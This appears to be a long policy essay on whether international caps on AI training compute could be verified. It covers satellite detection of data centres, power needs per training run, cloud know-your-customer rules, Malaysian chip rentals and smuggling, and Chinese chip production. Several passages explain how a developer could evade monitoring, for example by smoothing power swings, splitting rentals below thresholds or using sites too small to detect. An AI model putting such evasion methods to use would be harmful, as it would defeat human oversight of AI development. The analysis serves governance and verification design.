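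Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number at about 500. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres are above 0.1 MW, but so are millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone.

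The number of candidate sites matters because a photograph alone is rarely enough to identify a data centre. Baker and colleagues expect satellite, aerial and infrared images to work best when combined with inspections of suspect sites. An inspectorate could probably inspect 1,000 sites if their governments let it in, but not every supermarket-sized building with a chiller on the roof.

The main test of the 10 MW figure comes from the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program could start to fail anywhere in that range.

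Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the total sample size, so the perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret. At 95 per cent confidence, finding 10 sites out of 10 would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, while finding 100 out of 100 would mean a rate of at least 97 per cent.

They don't give the number of false alarms either, which matters just as much for a search. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, of which 20 are data centres above 10 MW, and two programs both recognise all 20. If the first also flags 1 per cent of the other buildings, it produces a list of about 1,020, about 1,000 of them wrongly flagged. If the second wrongly flags only one building in 10,000, its list has about 30, which inspectors could check in a few weeks.

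Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single public analysis. A more thorough search might detect smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to do so. But they conclude that deliberate concealment could hide even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though this would be difficult at the top of that range.

### Finding a site without a tip

Epoch AI's database is the nearest thing to a worldwide public search for large data centres. When it opened in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts their capacity at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15 per cent of all the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December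 the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

Outsiders could still find some of the unmapped half of the world's AI compute, because the search so far has been limited. The researchers began with the United States, mostly work from the biggest sites down, and leave out nearly everything that opened before 2024. Coverage tripled in about a year as they extended the search. They estimate coverage by comparing the compute at mapped sites with the total that chip makers have sold, which is a bit like Zucman's method for offshore wealth. This comparison shows how much compute is unmapped, but not where it is.

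The database also makes satellites look better at finding data centres than they are, because the search seldom starts with a satellite image. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, the news, social media and other people's databases. Reports in the *New York Times* alerted it to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi, some of them in Madison County. Its researchers searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes they find sites by chance, as when they were looking for part of a Meta data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, and came across others that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft.

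A compute haven might have no newspaper that would report a new data centre and no permits online, which would make the site harder to discover. Outsiders who know where to look may still be able to study it. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The smallest data centre that public researchers are likely to find without a tip seems to be closer to 100 MW than to 10 MW. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of compute. The Federation of American Scientists restricts its method to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and doubts that analysts could find even all of those from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic.

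Part of the reason is money. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering a country of 100,000 square kilometres once would cost at least $1.5 million. A research institute can't pay that every few months, but a government that took the matter seriously could. It would also need a way to search the images for data centres. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection of data centres as mostly conceptual so far, which is hard to reconcile with Clymer's results unless his program did well only on a small and tidy sample.

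Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay about a possible deal between the United States and China, is much more optimistic. It argues that most chips are in giant data centres that use whole power plants' worth of electricity and are very hard to hide. It cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that investigators could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. That may be right for such a deal, but the plan relies on chip companies' customer records as well as the size of the sites, and it assumes that both governments want the search to succeed. An outsider investigating an uncooperative host would have only satellite images and perhaps some of the records.

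### From a training cap to megawatts

A floor of 10 MW, or 100 MW, is low enough only if breaking the cap takes at least that much power.

An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second and might reach 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, one H100 does about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 320 of them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each, including each chip's share of the rest of the facility. The 320 chips therefore need about 0.4 MW. For runs of the same length, the number of chips and the power grow in proportion to the total FLOP.

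| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power for 90 days | Power for one year | Power for one year with 8-bit arithmetic and newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.4 MW | 0.1 MW | 0.02 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4 MW | 1 MW | 0.2 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 42 MW | 10 MW | 2 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 420 MW | 100 MW | 21 MW |

These figures are rough. If the chips reached only 30 per cent of their top speed, all the power requirements would be a third higher.

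A developer who is willing to wait can use a smaller site. A training run that lasts a year instead of 90 days needs about a quarter of the chips and power. Without a cap, the delay would let competitors get ahead before the model was ready, but if most of the world obeys a cap, there may be no competitors to worry about.

The last column adds two improvements in hardware use. The first is arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers behind the usual figure of 10^15. An H100 handles them twice as fast, and Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs already use them. A cap on the number of operations would count both formats equally, so the same chips could reach it in half the time by using 8-bit numbers.

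The other improvement is newer chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW of IT power, the power used by the computing equipment itself. For the third quarter of 2028 it projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW. IT power per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. Adding 20 per cent for cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI's usual allowance for Google, gives a total of 0.52 kilowatts, or 40 per cent of the 1.3 in the original calculation.

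With all three changes, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs 21 MW instead of 420 MW. This twentyfold reduction does not rely on better training methods or on splitting the run between sites.

The same calculation gives the largest run that fits under the detection floor. A 10 MW site can power about 7,700 H100s, which would do about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days or nearly 10^26 in a year. With 8-bit arithmetic and the efficiency projected for Omaha, the site could do almost 5 × 10^26 in a year.

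The strictest draft agreements fall well inside that range. A developer could break the ban at 10^24 FLOP in 90 days with less than half a megawatt, and the ban at 10^25 FLOP in the same time with about 4 MW. Analysts probably could not identify either site from satellite images, even if they knew which town to search.

The optimists have a good case that outsiders could detect violations of the two proposed bans at 10^27 FLOP. A developer in a hurry would need a site of more than 400 MW, larger than Colossus was in 2025, and could hardly build it unnoticed. A patient developer with the chips of 2028 would still need 21 MW, about twice the power at which Clymer's program worked. But that is well below the 50 to 100 MW at which public researchers start to have trouble, so catching that developer would take either a government's resources or a tip. Enough chips for a run this large could also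 go unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project expects 1.5 per cent of chips to escape tracing, which would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count. That is roughly enough for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP if they were H100s and in one place.

Limits on cluster size get harder to check from orbit as chips become more efficient, because the limits restrict computing speed while satellites photograph cooling equipment. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above about 10,000 H100s, which draw about 13 MW. At the efficiency projected for Omaha, an equally fast cluster would draw about 5 MW and might be too small to find from orbit. Clusters at the proposed thresholds for licensing or monitoring are already too small, since they draw between 20 kW and 1.3 MW, depending on the draft.

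None of this would hide a haven that wanted to keep up with today's frontier. At one count, Epoch AI had mapped 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, an average of just over 200 MW each, and the power of the largest has been doubling every ten months. A competitor would have to build something similar. A strict cap on compute removes the need for such large sites. If everyone else stops at 10^24 FLOP, a developer who does 10^25 in a 4 MW building has used ten times as much compute as any law-abiding rival. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, regulators will have reason to set caps lower still. Scher and Thiergart therefore rely less on searching for secret data centres than on tracking the chips they would need.

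## Does finding a data centre show who uses it, and for what?

To use chips on another continent, a developer signs a contract with a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power), uploads its code and data, starts the job and downloads the result. Its engineers don't have to visit the building. A satellite image of the data centre therefore can't show which country the work is for, let alone which company.

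Several firms may stand between a data centre and its end user. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report about a site in the Malaysian state of Johor. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL owned the building, and a company called Speedmatrix operated the Nvidia chips inside it for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Speedmatrix's Singaporean parent, Megaspeed, is under American investigation over smuggled chips. An investigator who looked up the building would have found YTL, and one who traced the chips might have got as far as Megaspeed, but only the rental contract would have shown that Alibaba was the user.

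### What Malaysia knows about its tenants

Chinese companies have been unable to import the most advanced American chips since 2022. They reportedly leased computing power instead from data centres in South-east Asia that could legally have the chips (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

Malaysian regulations don't require data centres to disclose their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). That half could power about 540,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. The true number of AI chips is probably much smaller, because Malaysian data centres also host ordinary cloud services for social media and online shops. Foreign governments are in roughly the same position as tax offices before the automatic exchange of bank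 account information, except that even the total is an industry guess.

Nvidia collects some of the information that Malaysia doesn't. It requires its cloud partners to provide some details about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer. The limit is loose, since a partner with 100 megawatts could still power 38,000 H100s for Chinese customers. To comply, a partner also has to know which of its customers are Chinese, and it may not recognise a Chinese company's subsidiary that is registered in Singapore.

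Some users have apparently moved data without using the internet. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Anyone monitoring Malaysia's international internet traffic would have missed the data going in and could have missed the models coming out. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

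The Malaysian trade ministry replied that it was checking whether anyone had broken a law. It added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions.

By November 2026 the Malaysian government was considering a law to monitor data centres. Applicants to build one would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of graphics processing units, the usual AI chips, that they bring in. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) doesn't list end users among the required disclosures. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that if a company bought chips for its own use in a data centre, he could not see what law would allow an investigation. Pressure to identify users is coming from abroad, as it did for Swiss banks. A week after his remarks, when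 Washington had changed its rules, the minister expected American authorities to demand more customer checks from firms with non-American clients, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

### Treating a cloud provider like a bank

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a know-your-customer scheme in which cloud providers would verify customers' identities, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the US government. These duties would apply only above a compute threshold, so a student renting a few chips would be exempt. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea by proposing that providers also check what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. A cloud provider can quickly suspend a customer, whereas a company that sells chips can't easily take them back.

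Much of the comparison with banking is sound. A cloud provider bills its customers, so it has to record how many chips each one used and for how long. A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs 3,200 H100s for 90 days, or 6.9 million chip-hours, which costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. A provider has few customers that large and can spend a week investigating each of them, which makes its job easier in one respect than that of a big bank with millions of account holders. The customer must also pay, usually through a bank that has made its own checks.

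The methods people use to hide money can also hide who uses a data centre. A shell company can sign a cloud contract as easily as it can open a bank account. For this reason, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), a note for exporters, advises chip sellers to trace the ultimate beneficial owner of the chips' end user. A cloud customer can also sublet its chips to someone else. A developer that owns its data centre has no cloud provider to report on it, much like a tax evader who sets up their own bank.

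Regulators would need information sooner for compute than for bank accounts. Banks can report accounts once a year because the tax is still due when the report arrives. A 90-day training run could start and finish between two yearly reports, so the developer would have the model before the second report arrived. Regulators would need the customer's name before the run starts, or soon after.

The records also differ in content. A bank's report gives the balance and the income, which is most of what a tax office wants to know. A cloud bill shows how many chip-hours a customer used, but not whether they went to training a forbidden model or recommending products to shoppers.

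### Renting chips under American law

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent advanced American chips that it was barred from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, concluded in 2009 that the controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

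The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to ask about remote users in January 2026, in a rule that otherwise loosened its controls. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. It also requires exporters to give BIS a list of any intended remote users from China, Russia and several other countries, according to the summary in *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

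A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute to certain companies. The companies covered are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

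Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers and who owns them, even indirectly. If a data centre starts serving such companies after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already served them have until mid-February 2027 to get one, or they risk losing access to future exports.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

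The table compares this with the other quantities of compute above, again assuming 1.3 kilowatts per H100 and 40 per cent of top speed.

| Compute available to Chinese customers | H100s | Power | Largest run in 90 days | Largest run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the US licence threshold | 760 | 1 MW | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 49% of a 100 MW Nvidia partner | 38,000 | 49 MW | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
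| Half of Malaysia's capacity, if it were all AI chips | 540,000 | 700 MW | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 7 × 10^27 FLOP |

A data centre at the threshold draws about a tenth as much power as the smallest one outsiders can recognise in satellite images. Customer records can therefore cover sites that satellite images miss. But someone using 760 H100s could still break a ban set at 10^24 FLOP in less than six weeks.

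A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of several providers. The rule adds up the compute in "linked data centres", which are networked to work as one, but unconnected providers have no obvious way of learning that they share a customer. Some bank customers similarly split a large deposit into many small ones to stay under a reporting limit.

Congress may add to the rule. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, responds to what its co-sponsor Josh Gottheimer called "simply renting what they can't buy". It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), whereas American banks must report suspicious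 transactions.

The November rule is the closest thing to a know-your-customer law for compute havens, but it has a different purpose from a compute cap and depends on where the customer comes from. If the world agreed to a cap and an American developer rented chips in Johor to exceed it, the rule would not prevent this. A government that wanted to enforce a cap could still reuse the rule's procedures for identifying customers.

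It is too early to know how well data centres will identify the owners behind their customers. The gaps in foreign banks' reports to Denmark are some reason to be cautious about expecting them to do it well.

### From the user to the use

The American rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each visitor. Applying the exemption requires knowing what the chips are used for. The customer's name isn't enough to show this, because a company like Alibaba runs online shops and also develops large language models.

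Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that cloud providers can learn, without reading the customer's data or code, how much compute a job used and what type of work it was.

The amount of computation is easier to establish. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days. Running at top speed without a pause, the chips would perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. The provider can therefore tell from the bill alone that the customer can't have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP on those chips. But the provider can't tell from the bill whether the customer broke a ban on training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more. At a realistic 40 per cent of top speed, the chips could have done one training run of 10^25 FLOP or a hundred unrelated jobs of 10^23 FLOP each.

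To tell one use from another, the provider has to look at how the chips behave. The main distinction is between training a model and deploying it (running the finished model for users). Most proposed caps apply to training, so a developer in a compute haven would have a reason to pass off training as deployment.

Power use offers one clue to whether a data centre is training a model or answering users' questions. In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate for a few seconds, exchange results, and then start the next step together, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each step. Chips that answer users' questions work on thousands of separate requests, and their combined power draw changes over the day as users become more or less active. An electricity meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes would miss the training pattern, so somebody would have to install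 a faster one.

Network traffic inside the building is probably a better clue. Developers often train many copies of a model at once on different parts of the data, and the copies have to combine their updates after each step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each copy contributes about one number per parameter, or 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Copies that serve users exchange almost no data with one another, and a thousand-word answer takes up only a few kilobytes. The monitor has to watch the traffic between copies specifically, because each copy of a large model runs on several chips that exchange a lot of data even during deployment.

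A developer who wants to mislead could undermine both clues. Power swings are hard on the grid, so operators already have a legitimate reason to smooth them out, and a dishonest operator could do the same with batteries or meaningless calculations to hide its activity. Methods that reduce traffic between copies of a model would weaken the network clue.

Training has also become more like deployment. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers and the developer adjusts it to favour the better ones. Producing those answers is the same operation as serving users, and it can take up most of the run. A monitor developed using older, simpler training runs might well classify much of this work as deployment.

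### Checking the work from inside

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, trace the cables, read the logs and question the staff. But they could not tell what a chip was computing by looking at it, and the operator could have falsified the logs to mislead them.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for states to check one another's large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, which could produce a signed record of what a chip has run. Two use separate devices attached to the hardware to monitor network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, such as whistleblowers reporting through protected channels. Having several methods helps because a state might secretly defeat one but would struggle to defeat them all.

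A network device could record a fingerprint of the data passing between chips. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The developer would declare what job the chips were doing and keep the program and data. Inspectors would later choose a few moments at random, and the developer would rerun those parts of the job on a computer that both sides trust. If the rerun produced the same fingerprints as the original, this would show that the chips were doing the declared work at those moments. The inspectors would never have to see the model, which matters because neither companies nor governments would let a rival copy it.

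The number of checks inspectors need depends on how small a diversion they must detect. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 H100s does legal work, and the developer secretly diverts 1 per cent of it to a banned training run. Those 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. If each check examines a random chip at a random moment and never makes a mistake, it has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the secret run. After 300 checks, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. To reach 10^25 FLOP in the same month, the developer would have to divert 10 per cent of the cluster, and 29 checks would give about the same chance of a hit. A stricter cap therefore takes more checks to verify on site, and it is also harder to verify by satellite.

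In practice, the checks would sometimes be wrong. Chips round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add numbers, so an honest rerun may differ in the last digits and produce a completely different fingerprint. Either developers would have to make their jobs exactly repeatable, which may slow them down, or inspectors would have to accept small differences and ensure that nobody could hide other work in them.

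How soon this could work depends partly on what an agreement needs to verify. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues (2025) find that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology, although developing and installing the equipment could take one or two years, or longer. Baker and colleagues also think that verification could eventually work, but warn that many of the devices do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attempt to fool them. The lack of such testing seems the more serious problem for havens, because a device that correctly labels the work of cooperative companies might still be fooled by customers who came to avoid the rules.

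The devices also have to be installed inside the data centre, and a host government can refuse to let anyone attach a monitor to the network. Outsiders would then depend on the provider's records, if they could get them, or on an employee willing to talk.

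## Can a compute haven move or restock as easily as money?

A depositor can move money to another country within a few days without leaving home, as some tax evaders did when the G20's treaties began to cover their havens. A compute haven's building and power supply stay in place, but its chips can travel by air freight and its customers' code and data can travel over the internet. So a customer may be able to leave within a day, even though the haven would need years to rebuild elsewhere.

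### Buildings and power

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that large American data centres take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from land clearing to 1 GW. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, a typical project of this kind, requires about two years, a few thousand construction workers and $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

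Getting electricity to a data centre can take longer than constructing the building. According to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*, the average wait for a 100 MW grid connection in Northern Virginia is seven years, and most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver a large transformer. But Northern Virginia is the world's largest data-centre market, so its connection times are a poor guide to those in a country with spare power. A developer can also avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. The wait for transformers is harder to avoid, since a haven would be buying from the same manufacturers as everyone else.

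A haven that already has a suitable building can open much sooner. Epoch AI usually allows 150 days between finishing the roof and starting operations, to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the authorities closed one site and its owner had an empty, powered building in another country, a reasonable guess is that the move would take about five months, which is still very slow compared with moving money between banks.

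These times are for sites that would stand out in a satellite image. Someone with 320 H100s could break a ban at 10^24 FLOP in 90 days using about 0.4 MW of power. Many existing commercial buildings could supply that, so the owner of the chips would not have to build anything.

Customers who rent their chips don't have to wait for construction. A finished model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, which an ordinary business connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry in about four and a half hours. A half-finished training run takes up several times as much space, because it includes the data needed to resume training, but it would still arrive within a day or so. The developer then needs a provider with enough free chips. Finding 1,000 is easy, but very few places have 100,000 in one cluster, and other customers have probably booked most of those clusters. Large compute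 users are therefore much less mobile than large depositors, while small users may be about as mobile as small depositors.

### Chips as cargo

Smugglers have kept supplying China with advanced AI chips despite American export controls. This is the best available evidence on whether a compute haven could restock against the wishes of the main chip-producing countries.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. It doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

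Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods. One starts where chips leave the legal supply chain. Allegations in indictments and investigative journalism from 2024 and 2025 cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this number because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000.

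The other method starts from the market for smuggled chips inside China, where selling them is legal, and multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year. Journalists' reports suggest there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Seventy-five sellers with 1,600 chips each would account for 120,000 chips, and a few very large sellers push the estimate higher. Epoch AI also adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate from this method is about 700,000 chips.

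The two methods agree fairly well, but they rely on some of the same cases. The estimate is also close to an earlier one of 452,000 from the newsletter ChinaTalk. This is weak confirmation, because both estimates drew on work by the same think tank, the Center for a New American Security.

Most of the uncertainty in the first method comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists have uncovered about 25 per cent of the smuggling, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 60 as the upper end). All else equal, a detection rate of 10 per cent gives an estimate eight times as large as a rate of 80 per cent.

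Epoch AI based the assumption partly on a 25 per cent detection rate for tax evasion and partly on a 33 per cent rate for corporate fraud. The 660,000 figure can't show that smuggled chips are as hard to detect as hidden money, because Epoch AI assumed something close to that to calculate it.

Epoch AI chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. Late discovery still lets a tax office bill for the earlier years, but by the time a government enforcing a compute cap learns of the chips, the forbidden training run might already be finished.

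#### Large cases and small seizures

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the American manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of its servers to a company that was sending them on to China. The indictment specifies that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and states elsewhere that most of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction went there. Epoch AI assumes that the true value of the servers that reached China was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The other case is the gap between the chips that Megaspeed imported and those that Nvidia later found in Megaspeed's data centres, which Epoch AI puts at up to 111,000 H100-equivalents.

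Public trade records reveal much less diversion. In September 2026 C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, about 0.5 per cent of the value of the alleged Supermicro diversion. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

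Since 2025, Malaysia has required permits to re-export advanced American chips, and its customs officers have begun to intercept shipments. On 5 June 2026 they found 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million) at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. On 15 October they seized another 30, worth $12.2 million. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs officials link this shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June.

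At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the two seized shipments were worth about 800 H100s. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, or about 1,300 a day, so the seizures amount to less than a day's smuggling. Yet 800 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in just over five weeks. Under the strictest draft agreement, customs officers would have to stop almost every shipment of this size, and no customs service does that for any other product that fits in an aircraft.

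Export controls are a fairly weak form of chip tracking, however, so this record doesn't show that a stronger form would fail. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a chip registry, which lists who holds each AI chip and where it is. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and would ask about a missing chip within weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even under a low cap, though they concede that stealing enough chips in transit gets easier as fewer are needed.

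Chips already in use would be harder to register. Epoch AI, in a count cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. A haven could buy some of these chips second-hand before an agreement took effect.

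Being unable to restock matters more to a haven if its competitors keep scaling up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about as much compute as the world had at the end of 2025. Without a cap, a haven's share of the world's compute would halve in about a year if it received no new chips. Under a cap, its competitors would have stopped scaling up their training runs, and its old chips would remain useful until they broke down. Chips wear out, unlike money, but they last for years, long enough for many 90-day training runs.

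### The few companies that can make more

AI chips come from a supply chain with several bottlenecks. A factory prints the circuits on silicon with a lithography machine, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Finally, another factory mounts the processor and memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections, a step called advanced packaging.

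ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and TSMC dominates both manufacturing and advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the memory for AI chips at scale. They conclude that governments could halt all production of new AI chips if they had to, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today because the machinery is too large and complex.

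Finance has one comparable bottleneck. Most international banks need access to American markets, and the United States used that need to make FATCA work. But a bank that loses access still has its deposits and can take more from local customers, while a compute haven without a chip industry has no local source of chips.

All of this assumes that the countries with chip factories cooperate. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead the coalition together, so countries outside it would have almost nobody to buy chips from. If China stayed out, it could make chips for itself and perhaps for others.

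#### What China can make

China has not been able to import an EUV machine since 2019, when the United States pressed the Netherlands to block a sale. But it imported about 180 of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). Chinese factories can use the best of these to make 7-nanometre chips, which TSMC began producing in 2018, by printing each layer in several passes. The lack of EUV machines has made Chinese chips worse and more expensive, but has not stopped China from making them.

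Low and colleagues expect China to have its own EUV machines in large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s, and its own immersion DUV machines, the best kind of DUV machine, in the mid-2030s. They base this on how long ASML took. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

A month later, the forecast for DUV already looked slow. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) relays a report that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, with the first due at three Chinese chipmakers that year. That may not amount to mass production, since *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the planned output at five machines a year, against 130 from ASML. A handful of machines doesn't refute a forecast about large-scale use, but it makes the mid-2030s look more like the late end of the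 range.

EUV seems much further away. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years. The prototype's reported performance is far below what a chip factory needs, and the experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade.

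For now, memory limits Chinese AI chip production more than lithography does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. About half of the 2026 chips will use a slower kind of memory. Another 430,000 will use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025, and 80,000 will use memory smuggled more recently. That leaves about 240,000 with high-bandwidth memory made in China.

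Even this number may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei hadn't named the source of the memory it was shipping.

A haven that expects to be cut off can stockpile parts first. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the stockpile to run out until 2026. Negotiations over a compute cap would probably take years, giving possible havens the same opportunity to stock up.

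#### Four per cent of Nvidia

Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia will ship in 2026. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia is the right way to judge whether China can overtake the United States, but to judge whether a chip-making non-party could defeat a compute cap, it is more useful to compare its output with the cap.

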